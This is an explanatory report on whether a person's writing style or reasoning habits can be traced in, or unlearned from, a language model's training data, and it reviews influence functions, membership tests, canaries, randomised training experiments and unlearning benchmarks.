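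Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tried the calculation in reverse for prose style in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Their method, DABGO, takes a passage the model wrote and slightly trains two copies of the model, one to make the passage more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then measures which training samples differ most in loss between the copies. The method assumes that if training on the passage strongly affects a sample's loss, that sample also strongly influenced the passage.

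The researchers trained a small model on about two million tokens of out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. They gave it an opening sentence by each author and traced the continuation. As a quick check, they updated the model once on the 20 samples each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the continuation changed.

| Method for choosing the 20 samples | Average change in probability |
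|---|---|
| DABGO | 471% |
| Text embeddings | 259% |
| Word overlap | 104% |
| TrackStar | 61% |
| Random choice | 43% |

Text embeddings did better when the researchers used only one or three samples, which fits the idea that an author's style is spread over many passages. The measure counts changes in either direction, so a sample that made the continuation less likely would also count as influential.

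A stricter check involved retraining the model from scratch without the top samples. Removing the samples chosen by DABGO raised the loss on the continuation more than removing those chosen by the other methods. This is direct evidence of counterfactual influence, but it covers only four continuations, few enough that random variation between training runs could matter. It may also not be evidence about style. When the opening came from a Civil War novel by Edward P. Roe, the top sample was another first-person battle scene from the same book, which could be influential because of its subject matter as well as its syntax.

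### Tracing a real group of contributors

*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) is the closest published case to a contributor's situation. It tries to trace the influence of 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a small group of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia.

They first took 36 sections the group had edited and paired each with another section of the same article, such as a supermarket's financial history. With TrackStar and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the edited sections made up 68% of the top five results for questions about animal welfare. For other questions about the same companies, they made up 52%, roughly chance level.

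The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on 118 edited sections and 118 random passages from Wikipedia, and applied MAGIC. They did this five times, each with the training data in a different order. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents were all edits by the group in every run. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten were. The ranking of individual edits was less stable, and even the most consistent edit was in the top ten in only four of the five runs. A contributor therefore has reason to trust a total over many documents more than the score of any one.

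The results show that text about animal welfare helps a model predict text about animal welfare. Because the comparison passages were about other subjects, the results do not show that the group's own way of writing mattered. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need animal welfare text by other people to separate the effect of topic from that of writing style. Similarly, a study that compared Brandt's tenancy rulings with random web pages would find that his rulings matter for tenancy questions, but it would find the same for Adler's.

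In a further experiment with two separately fine-tuned models, the one trained on the edits predicted animal welfare text 32% better, on a loss-based measure, than the one trained on the random passages. The test text was held out according to the study's abstract, but according to its methods section each model was tested on the same two sets used for training, so part of the improvement may come from memorising that text. The experiments also measure the effect of a small fine-tuning set in which the group wrote half of the documents, so they cannot show how much 125 edits changed a model trained on all of Wikipedia and much of the web.

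### Reading a person from a model's activations

Activation probing examines a model's internal activations without using its training data. A tester runs many texts through the model, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier on them to predict something about each text, such as its author or average word length. If the classifier works on new texts, the activations contain that information.

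Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, used probes to study networks that judge whether two academic passages come from the same team of authors. The networks had the same starting weights and training data but compared passages in different ways. One averaged the vectors of all tokens before comparing, while the others compared tokens or pairs of tokens directly. Direct comparison put four times as many correct passages in the top 20 results as averaging did.

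The probes could not explain this gap. Word length, punctuation and the frequency of words such as "the" were about equally readable in all the networks, at every layer. They were just as readable in a network that had not been trained to recognise authors.

To find out which layers mattered, the researchers ran a passage by different authors through each network and replaced its activations at one layer with those from a passage by the right authors. If the network then ranked the passage correctly, that layer already held the information needed for the final comparison. This happened by about layer 10 in the averaging network and by layer 15 or 16 in the others. The features were available throughout, but where and how well a network used them depended on how it compared the passages. The layer numbers may not carry over to a chatbot, because these networks compare texts instead of writing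 them and the features all concern prose. The distinction between features that can be read from a network and features it uses does carry over.

Steering and ablation test more directly whether a model uses a feature. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes, as with the cat preference in the subliminal learning experiments, and ablation sets chosen activations to zero. In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for neurons in GPT-2 that responded differently to Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and to an AI imitation of it. Amplifying the neurons that responded more strongly to Melville's text produced shorter words, longer sentences and more semicolons. But zeroing the 50 neurons in one layer that best separated the two texts raised the literary style score from 0.79 to nearly 1, although one would expect it to fall.

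The experiment is too crude to support firm conclusions. It used only three prompts, all from the story, and scored style by counts such as word length and commas. The reported effect sizes differ between the text and the tables. Even without steering, the model continued the opening line with something close to Melville's next sentence, so verbatim memorization may have affected the comparison. Still, the experiment illustrates why a tester should not assume that neurons that respond to a person's writing also produce it.

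None of these methods shows where a model's information came from. A probe learns to separate Brandt from Adler because the tester supplies labelled rulings by both. It could succeed on a model trained on neither, just as the general-purpose network contained the features that identify academic authors. A steering direction computed from Brandt's rulings already contains information about him, as does a prompt that includes sample rulings.

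This test also lacks a reference model trained without his rulings as a control. If a probe separates neutral versions of the two judges' reasoning with 80% accuracy in both models, his rulings added nothing that the probe can detect. If accuracy is 80% in the model trained on his rulings and 60% in the reference model, that training probably made the distinction easier to detect, whether or not the model uses it.

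### A person-level analysis

A developer could combine these methods to estimate Brandt's influence on reasoning.

1. Take the paired neutral rulings from the membership test, in Brandt's version (B) and Adler's (A). Define the behaviour as the average of ln p(B) − ln p(A), so that a higher score means the model finds Brandt's reasoning more natural.
2. Choose 99 other judges from the training data as matched controls, with rulings from the same period.
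3. Estimate the influence of every document by these 100 people on the behaviour, and add up the scores for each person.
4. Repeat the calculation for two comparison behaviours. One is a preference for Brandt's wording over Adler's when the reasoning is the same, and the other is the probability of correct answers about tenancy law.
5. Repeat everything with a second approximation and, if possible, with models trained on the same data in a different order.

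These invented results, in nats, show how to read the outcome.

| Behaviour | Brandt's summed influence | Average control | Controls above Brandt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt's reasoning over Adler's | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Brandt's wording over Adler's | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Correct answers on tenancy law | 0.50 | 0.55 | 54 |

Brandt contributes an ordinary amount to the model's knowledge of the law, so supplying more or better text than his colleagues cannot alone explain a high score on the other behaviours. He ranks second of 100 on reasoning, a rank that a randomly picked judge would reach or beat only 2% of the time. If he had ranked first on wording but fiftieth on reasoning, we would conclude that the model had absorbed his prose style. The average control's positive score on reasoning suggests that many judges push the model in the same direction.

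This would take less computation than most attribution studies. According to Ruis and colleagues, ranking a pretraining collection for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining. Here the developer needs only gradients for documents by 100 people and an estimate of the curvature, which Ruis and colleagues made from 100,000 documents. Identifying who wrote each document in the pretraining data is harder.

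The sums would still be estimates, with all the weaknesses Luo and colleagues found. Before relying on them, the developer should repeat the fine-tuning several times, each time leaving out a different one of the 100 people, and check that removing the people with the largest sums changes the behaviour most.

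## Can one person's contribution be separated from that of people who think alike?

Leaving one person's documents out of training shows what those documents added, but not how much of the model's behaviour began with that person, because habits of reasoning spread from one writer to another. Suppose Brandt learned from a law professor, whose textbook is online, to start with hardship. His former clerks now write rulings the same way, appeal courts quote him, a law review has analysed his method, and lawyers who appear before him open with the children in the home. A developer who deletes Brandt's own documents leaves all of this in the training data.

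The clerks would write differently if Brandt had never been a judge, but the professor's textbook would be the same. Under the counterfactual definition, neither the clerks' rulings nor the textbook counts as his contribution. One could instead ask how the model would behave in a world where he had never written anything. Part of the clerks' rulings would then count as his, but nobody can collect that world's training data.

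The model may have learned the habit from Brandt or from the people around him. Both explanations predict the same answers to every tenancy question, so asking more of these questions cannot show which is correct. Statisticians call this an identification problem. User inference has the same problem, because Brandt's new rulings could still score highly if the developer trained the model on the clerks' rulings but not on his.

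Something similar may happen with prose. When Nik Khah compared two model families on six novels, the family with relatively more copies of a novel in its training data usually predicted that novel better. The rank correlation across the novels was −0.94 for models with about 7 billion parameters. It was only −0.49 for larger models, which counts against memorization as the explanation, because larger models usually memorize more. Nik Khah suspects that each family is better at predicting some authors' prose, perhaps because of its other training data, but six novels are too few to be sure.

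### Ten bloggers who argue alike

Suppose ten bloggers write about public policy, and each begins by asking how similar policies turned out elsewhere. A developer trains models on different numbers of these blogs and measures how often each model begins its answers to new policy questions the same way. In this invented example, the rate starts at 20%, and each extra blog closes half of the remaining gap to 50%.

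| Blogs in the training data | Answers that open with the comparison |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00% |
| 1 | 35.00% |
| 2 | 42.50% |
| 5 | 49.06% |
| 9 | 49.94% |
| 10 | 49.97% |

Removing any one of the ten bloggers, such as Cole, from the full set lowers the figure by 0.03 percentage points, so the individual effects add up to only 0.3 points. Removing all ten together lowers it by 30 points.

In a small demonstration in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), most of a classifier's training points belonged to clusters. Removing a single point changed the classifier's decisions only when it was the one point without neighbours.

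Adding up the effects of inclusion errs in the other direction. Cole's blog alone raises the figure by 15 points, as would any of the others, so the ten effects would add up to 150 points, five times the true total. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this double counting for pairs of near-duplicate examples, where each looks highly influential alone but adding both has about the same effect as adding one.

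In one sense, the model has not absorbed Cole's style of reasoning. It would argue in almost exactly the same way without her blog, so her individual influence is practically zero. This is the relevant sense for a developer deciding whether retraining without her blog would change anything.

The other answer is that the model absorbed a style from ten people, including Cole. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, can give each person a share. Cole's Shapley value is the average amount the figure rises when her blog is added, taken over every order in which the ten blogs could be added. *Local Shapley* (2026) describes the value as a data point's average marginal contribution over all possible coalitions. Since the ten blogs are interchangeable here, each gets a tenth of the 30 points, or 3. This answer is more useful for dividing a payment.

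Calculating the division exactly would mean training a model on each of the 1,024 combinations of the ten blogs. Cole's share also shrinks as more people argue like her, and with a hundred such bloggers it would be only 0.3 points. If Cole invented the approach and the other nine copied it, she would still get 3 points, because the calculation depends only on the models' behaviour, not on where the idea came from.

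Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that such disagreements are not necessarily errors, because influence depends on the behaviour measured, the change made to the data and the retraining method. They used an image classifier simple enough for them to calculate the effects accurately. Removing examples and giving them extra weight still produced different rankings of the examples' influence.

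Neither answer concerns habits that only Cole has. If she is the only one who also asks who will administer a policy, a tester could measure that habit separately, and removing her blog might well reduce it. For Brandt, the most useful disputes are those where he disagrees with his professor and clerks as well as with Adler. If no such disputes exist, no experiment on the model's decisions can separate his reasoning from theirs, though an experiment could still measure the effect of the whole group. *GUDA* (2026) defines influence this way for image generators, by comparing a model trained on everything with one trained without a group of images, such as those in one artistic style.

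### Why membership tests cannot prove use

A contributor might settle for proof that the developer used their documents at all. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership tests cannot provide this proof. To convince a judge, the contributor must show that the test would rarely be positive if the developer had not used the documents. Measuring that false-positive rate directly means training the model many times without the documents and counting how often the test is still positive. Outsiders have neither the rest of the training data nor the training procedure, and retraining a large model even once costs too much.

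Testers usually estimate how often a test raises false alarms by running it on other documents that the developer cannot have used. Zhang, Das and colleagues give a simple case where this fails. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain article have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while every model has a loss of 1 on all other unused articles. Testers who treat a loss below 0.5 as proof that the article was used would accuse an innocent developer half the time, but they would see no false alarms on the other articles.

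Finding suitable comparison documents is also hard, as the problem with dates in WikiMIA showed. Articles from just before and just after the training cutoff match each other more closely, but the developer may have copied the website a year before the cutoff, and then neither group would be in the training data.

Dataset inference avoids the problem of dates by using unpublished drafts, but publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random, so that the first Harry Potter book could have been about Leo Osborne. A model trained without the book would still predict the Harry Potter version more easily, because its training data includes reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan pages. Similarly, a model trained only on text from courts that quote Brandt could predict his published rulings better than his drafts.

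### Tests based on a random choice

A contributor can avoid retraining by making a random choice before publication and later checking whether the model reflects it. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend inserting a random canary. Before publishing a page, the contributor draws a string at random from a large set, such as all nine-digit numbers, and hides it in the page. Later, the contributor ranks the strings in the set by the model's loss on them. If the developer did not use the page, the model's ranking has nothing to do with the draw. Only k strings can occupy the top k places, so with N strings in the set:

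False-positive rate ≤ k / N

With 1,000 strings, a test that counts a detection when the drawn string ranks in the top ten has a false-positive rate of at most 1%. This guarantee holds only if nobody copies the string elsewhere, so the string should be meaningless and hard to notice. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that human readers would overlook, with error rates controlled strictly enough for use in court.

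Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept watermarks, in which a secret random key makes some words slightly more common throughout a text. They accept long verbatim passages too, reasoning that a model would almost never produce one by chance. But verbatim output may not prove the model trained on that exact passage. When Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an experiment on this question in *Train Once, Answer All*, their model completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word without having been trained on them in that form.

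A canary can prove that a developer used a page, but because it has to be meaningless, it cannot show that a model absorbed anyone's reasoning. It also cannot help with writing that is already public. Brandt could try randomising a habit instead. He might choose one of the 120 possible orders of five minor considerations by lot and follow it for years. If a model later gave that order the highest probability of the 120, the odds of this happening by chance would be less than 1%. But his clerks would probably copy the order, so the result would show that his reasoning had reached the model, but not whether it came from his own rulings. None of these studies tried randomising a habit.

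Developers have another source of known randomness, the order in which they shuffled the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., October 2025) uses it to test whether one model derives from another. Models tend to predict text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, so the original developer checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probabilities to the later texts in a sample of the training data. If another company trained the suspect model independently, its probabilities cannot depend on the original's random order, even if both companies used the same texts. The developer can therefore calculate exactly how likely a given correlation between order and probability is to arise by chance.

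The correlations were usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the researchers could detect them by using up to a million short sequences. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. Similarity between models was less reliable, because independent models trained on similar data could behave more alike than a model and its own fine-tuned version. The same problem arises with Brandt and his clerks, but a shuffled order solves it only for models, because an independently trained model could not have learned the order.

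Brandt probably could not use this method even if the developer disclosed the order of his rulings. Passages from one ruling usually enter training together, so each ruling counts as roughly one data point. He would need about 800 rulings for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, and about 80,000 for a correlation of 0.01.

### Randomising whose data goes in

The strongest feasible experiment would randomly select which people's writing is included in the training data, rather than which strings. A developer or researchers with an open model and its training data could run it, and fine-tuning would make it affordable.

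1. The researchers collect documents by several dozen contributors, including some who think alike. Each contributor also decides a set of new problems in private.
2. For each training run, they toss a coin for every contributor to decide whether to include that person's documents. They replace the documents of anyone they leave out with the same amount of text by a matched control.
3. They train each model with a new random seed, the number that sets its starting weights and the order of its data.
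4. They give each finished model the new problems without naming anyone, and reduce its answers to the fixed form described for imitation probes.
5. For each contributor, they compare how well the answers match that person's own in the runs with and without their documents.

Because of the coin tosses, the two groups of runs differ only by chance in everything else, including how many of Brandt's clerks have data in them. The same runs can be used to test every contributor, since each person's data is in about half of them. Other people's writing about Brandt stays in all the runs, as in the control suggested for recognition tests.

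Step 2 uses replacement text because inserting any text can change a model. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, most of them with a short passage inserted into one training batch. At the end of training, the group that differed most from the models with no insertion was one tested on a passage it had never seen. Comparison with the models that had no insertion could have made this general drift look like an effect of the passage.

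Tossing a separate coin for each person changes what the experiment measures. In the blogging example, each run would include about half of Cole's nine colleagues, so her blog would add more than it does to the full set. Her average effect would be 1.1 points, while removing her from the full set gives 0.03 and her Shapley value is 3. To measure leave-one-person-out influence strictly, the researchers must train some models on everyone and others on everyone except Cole. To measure the group's influence, they should toss one coin for all ten people, because ten separate coins would leave out the whole group only once in 1,024 runs.

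Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten unrelated experiments inside a single training run to avoid a separate run for each. They used models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and changed 1.8% of the data in total. Additional training from existing checkpoints indicated that the experiments barely affected one another. A developer could include a random half of 1,000 contributors in one run, then compare how well the model matches those included and those left out. This would show whether the model absorbs its contributors' reasoning on average, but not whether it absorbed Brandt's. Contributors who think alike would also affect one another's results far more than unrelated experiments do.

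In one of the ten experiments, replacing 0.09% of the training data with artificial school mathematics problems made the model better at such problems, and slightly better at ones that needed more steps than any in the training data. A small share of the data can therefore change how a model reasons, although this share came to 180 million tokens, far more than one judge's rulings contain.

### How many training runs are needed?

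The number of runs needed in each arm, meaning with or without the contributor's data, is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

Here δ is the true difference between the arms' average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false positive when the data has no effect. The 0.84 sets the statistical power, the chance of detecting a true difference of size δ, at 80%. If δ is 0.02, or two percentage points of agreement with Brandt, and σ is 0.03, then n is 2 × 7.84 × 2.25, or about 36 runs per arm and 72 in total.

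| True difference | Runs per arm, if σ is 0.03 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 142 |
| 0.005 | 565 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Detecting the 0.03-point effect of removing Cole would take more than 150,000 runs per arm, while a handful would be enough to detect the 30-point effect of removing all ten bloggers. Testing many people also requires more runs. If the researchers test 100 contributors whose data has no effect, about five will appear influential by chance. To detect a difference of 0.02 while keeping the risk of any such error to 5%, they need about 85 runs per arm.

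Asking each model more questions does not replace training more models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that all of a model's answers come from a single training run, so their errors are correlated. If one run happens to produce a lenient model, that model may be lenient in 20,000 disputes as well as in 200.

Using the same seed for one run in each arm may do little to cancel the noise. Speck and Shepard's matched models were identical until the insertion, but pairing them by seed gained almost nothing on their main measure. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a related result for a model with 300 million parameters. Varying only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, caused nearly as much variation in loss as varying both.

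### How noisy is training?

A standard deviation of 0.03, or three percentage points, is plausible, but the noise depends on the test and the training method. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had average scores across a set of tasks that differed by at most 0.5 points, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model, reports standard deviations mostly between one and three points, but up to 6.9 for code. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between LoRA fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the 3.4-point margin of error expected from a 1,000-question test.

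Most of these tests have correct answers, so their results may vary less than decisions on which competent people disagree. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) is a closer comparison because it measures cognitive biases in fine-tuned models. The bias scores varied moderately across three seeds, slightly more than knowledge-test scores did, but averaging over the seeds revealed stable patterns. If σ for Brandt's disputes were 0.06, the experiment would need 142 runs per arm instead of 36. The researchers should therefore estimate σ from a pilot before choosing the number of runs.

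Leave-one-out experiments need many training runs to measure small effects. *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model 2,550 times to measure the effects of removing 50 sequences, one at a time, from a set of only 1,024. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that retraining noise often hides the effect of removing one example. Removing a person's whole archive should have a larger effect, unless other people's writing makes it redundant.

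The effect may also fade during training. Fifty steps after Speck and Shepard inserted a 194-token passage, the models that had trained on it predicted it better than models that hadn't, by about 0.04 nats per token. By the end of training, more than 9,000 steps later, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference for either of the two passages they tested. The experiment would probably have detected an effect that had stayed the same size for one passage, but it was too noisy to tell whether the effect had faded for the other. Bordt and Pawelczyk likewise found that watermarks were easier to detect in data from late in training. The researchers should therefore add each contributor's documents at the same stage in every run, or randomise the stage too.

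### Do small-model results carry over?

Nobody will train a leading model 72 times to answer one contributor's question. *Signal and Noise* (2025) considers even measuring the noise between seeds too expensive at that scale. Researchers would have to use smaller models, and some evidence suggests this can work. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data affected the predictions of large models and of models up to 175 times smaller in very similar ways, but that models 370 times smaller did not predict the effects on large models well. If these factors refer to training compute, training a model 175 times smaller 72 times would take about 41% as much compute as training the large model once.

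That study changed the overall mix of training data rather than one person's share of it, and its results may not apply to reasoning style. A small model may also be unable to follow Brandt's reasoning at all. Removing his rulings from the training data would then not change its decisions, even if it would change a larger model's. The researchers can test whether the small model can follow his reasoning by putting several of his rulings in its prompt, as in an imitation probe.

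## Does unlearning remove a person's style or only their text?

Retraining a model without one person's documents would also be the surest way to delete their influence, but no developer will retrain a leading model every time someone asks. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. The developer splits the training data into a forget set, such as everything by Brandt, and a retain set, which is everything else. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as a model that behaves like one trained only on the retain set. Under the counterfactual definition, Brandt's influence on the unlearned model should be zero on every test.

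A model that meets this goal may still put hardship first if the retain set includes his clerks' rulings. Unlearning has removed too much if the model never mentions hardship.

### Negative Preference Optimisation

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, making the unwanted text less probable. The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent keeps changing the weights even after the model can no longer predict those passages, and this damages the model's other abilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

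Their alternative, Negative Preference Optimisation (NPO), adapts a method for training models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats every passage in the forget set as a rejected answer and does without the preferred ones. Its loss is:

Loss = (2/β) × average of ln[ 1 + (p / p₀)^β ]

Here p is the probability that the model now gives a passage, p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning began, and β is a setting that controls how soon the pressure eases. Lowering p lowers the loss, but never below zero. Each passage's gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

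Weight = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀, so the weight is 1 and the two methods do the same thing. As the passage becomes less probable, the weight shrinks. These are the values when β is 0.1:

| Fall in the passage's log-probability (nats) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.01 |

NPO therefore mostly leaves a passage alone once the model has become much less likely to produce it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. Developers usually add an ordinary training loss on the retain set, which helps preserve the model's other abilities.

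The formula gives some reason to expect that NPO would remove wording before reasoning. The weight depends on the probability of the whole passage. In the invented example used earlier for user inference, training raised the probability of a ruling by 40 nats, and only 2 of those came from the order of Brandt's considerations. NPO could lower the ruling's probability by 30 nats through names, phrases and subject matter, then nearly stop, leaving the order of considerations almost unchanged. It could also remove too much, because it pushes down the probability of every token in the ruling, including legal reasoning that Brandt shares with Adler, and only the retain set protects that reasoning. The experiments on NPO did not test either prediction.

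### Benchmarks that test facts

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a widely used benchmark containing 20 question-and-answer pairs, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set and make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They then use a statistical test to compare its results on the forgotten authors with those of a model fine-tuned only on the rest. The method passes if the p-value is above 0.05, although this means only that the test found no clear difference. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's general performance.

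A typical question in TOFU is which genre an invented author mainly writes in. These invented authors never wrote anything, so the model has none of their style or reasoning to forget. An equivalent question about Brandt would be which law school he attended.

The model's wrong answers are more informative about style than its scores. After unlearning with NPO and a retain term, the model tended to answer in fluent sentences with the same structure as the correct answers but the wrong names and facts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves "answer templates and linguistic structures" while NPO removes particular facts. This is the right outcome on TOFU, because a model that had never seen the forgotten authors would have learned the same templates from the others. It would be a failure if the template were Brandt's own way of setting out a case.

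### An experiment on literary style

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, measured style directly. They had language models translate passages from pre-1900 works by eleven Dutch authors into modern Dutch and English, because the small model they later trained struggled with the old spelling and vocabulary. They made about 500 training pairs, each with a request for a scene and the matching passage. For each language, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on all the pairs, then used NPO to make it unlearn roughly 130 of them. The forget set included every book by some authors and only certain books by others.

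Their scoring system, PSALM, uses another model, GPT-5-nano, to compare each output with the original passage. The writing style score covers vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical habits, paragraph organisation and tone. The narrative voice score covers features such as point of view and the narrator's distance from the characters. GPT-5-nano gives each measure one of five scores from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical), and the table shows the averages.

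| Stage | Works to forget, English | Works to forget, Dutch | Works to retain, English | Works to retain, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| After unlearning | about 0.25–0.35 | about 0.25–0.35 | about 0.83–0.86 | about 0.83–0.86 |

On the works to be forgotten, every English output and about 90% of Dutch outputs from the fine-tuned models contained the original passage word for word. A copied passage has the same style as the original, so the style scores near 1 do not show that the models had learned anyone's style. Unlearning reduced these exact matches to zero, which must account for much of the fall in the style scores.

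Scores after unlearning are meaningful only relative to those of the untouched model, which scored 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch. Against that baseline, unlearning reversed roughly 80% to 90% of the increase in English and 70% to 80% in Dutch. Scharrenberg and Sun regard the remaining increase as a lasting imprint of the books.

That may be right, but the comparison is unfair because the models answered different prompts. The original models were asked about general scenarios and themes, while the fine-tuned and unlearned models were given the training questions, which asked for the author's style and mentioned characters or events from the passage. Such prompts could bring any model's output closer to the original passage. Measures of shared wording also averaged 0.11 to 0.13 after unlearning, compared with 0.05 and 0.04 before fine-tuning, so some of the remaining similarity may be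 names and phrases. Scharrenberg and Sun report a formal test of whether the unlearned models had returned to baseline, but the table compares them with the fine-tuned models, and only on the retained works.

The untouched model is also the wrong reference, because unlearning should produce a model fine-tuned on the retained works alone. The study did not train one. Such a model would probably score above the baseline on the forgotten works too, because it would have been trained on other nineteenth-century Dutch fiction, some of it by the same authors. Machine translation may also have given all the books some shared habits of style, which a model could legitimately learn from the retained works. The unlearned model's remaining score above the baseline could therefore come from the forgotten books, the prompts, or the retained books.

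The judge adds some uncertainty. Scharrenberg and Sun tested it on 50 pairs of texts prepared with a known degree of similarity, scoring each pair five times. Of the 250 scores, 237 fell within 0.2 of the intended value, which shows that the judge applies its instructions consistently. But nobody has compared its scores with the opinions of literary scholars or copyright lawyers, as Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge. Average scores can also hide the cases that matter most to an author. After unlearning, some outputs still scored as very similar or nearly identical on individual measures, especially characters and setting.

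The high scores on the retained works are mostly what the method is supposed to achieve, and the models still reproduced about half of the retained passages exactly. But these scores are awkward for an author who asks a developer to remove only one of their books, because the developer has no reason to remove a style that also appears in the others. A correctly unlearned model should go on writing in that style.

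Only the scores for plot structure, which measure how a story arranges its events, might concern reasoning style. These fell too, but PSALM compares each output with a single known passage, so it cannot test whether a habit carries over to new cases.

### Forgetting can be narrow

Unlearning often removes a fact only when a tester asks for it in the expected way. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, measured this across languages. They fine-tuned three families of models on facts in one language at a time, made the models unlearn the facts in that language, and tested them in 173 others. For each language, they calculated how much of the acquired knowledge was left:

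Share remaining = (unlearned − retrained) / (fine-tuned − retrained)

Each term is the average probability that a model assigns to the correct answers, and "retrained" means a model fine-tuned without the facts. Zero means perfect unlearning, and 100% means that unlearning had no effect. The researchers stopped each method once it had removed about 95% of the knowledge in the original language, so that no method could look better by doing more damage.

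| Method | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Share remaining in the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff, gradient ascent with a retain term | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU, which disrupts internal representations | 18.0% | 75.4% |

GradDiff did best partly because it suppressed the correct answers too much. When the researchers asked and scored the questions in other languages, it made those answers less probable on average than in a model that had never seen the facts. Even within one language, a supposedly forgotten answer could remain accessible through a different script or phrasing.

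These results concern facts, but they may matter more for reasoning style than for prose style. Brandt could still put hardship before the lease when writing in Welsh, though his English punctuation and favourite phrases would not carry over. If a developer made the model unlearn only his English rulings, it might keep the habit when answering in other languages.

Indirect questions can also recover knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, found that questions requiring several steps of inference tend to use different pathways in a model than direct questions do, and that unlearning often leaves those pathways intact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can infer an apparently erased fact from related facts it still holds. *Leak@k* shows that forgotten knowledge can also reappear when a tester collects several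 answers to the same question. If a model reveals something in 5% of its answers, a tester who collects 20 has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

*ShadowBench* (2026) comes closest to the case of a person, since its main unlearning target was Elon Musk. The overlap between the model's answers and the original text collapsed after one pass through the unlearning data, but the model still identified Musk in its step-by-step reasoning and used this to answer indirect questions. It stopped doing so only when its general abilities were breaking down. A separate check used 50 questions that a model had answered correctly. When the model was forbidden to mention the person's name while reasoning, its accuracy fell to 63%, so the name was helping it reach the answers.

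Some of this evidence may exaggerate the failure of unlearning. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues argued that some tests give the model so much new information that they reteach it what it had forgotten. They also found that results vary widely across tasks and that many tests rely on misleading correlations. They concluded that current evaluations may both overstate and understate the success of unlearning, and recommended tests that add as little information as possible.

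An imitation probe with five of Brandt's rulings in the prompt would break that rule. An unlearned model has not failed, however, if it infers a fact from related facts in the retain set, because a model retrained on that set could do the same. For someone as famous as Musk, nobody has a comparable model trained without data about the person, so it is hard to say how much a successfully unlearned model should still know.

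Unlearning can also look more complete than it is when a test stays too close to the original text. Scharrenberg and Sun cite Jia and colleagues, who found that a model can pass the usual tests on a book and still reproduce material derived from it, such as fan fiction.

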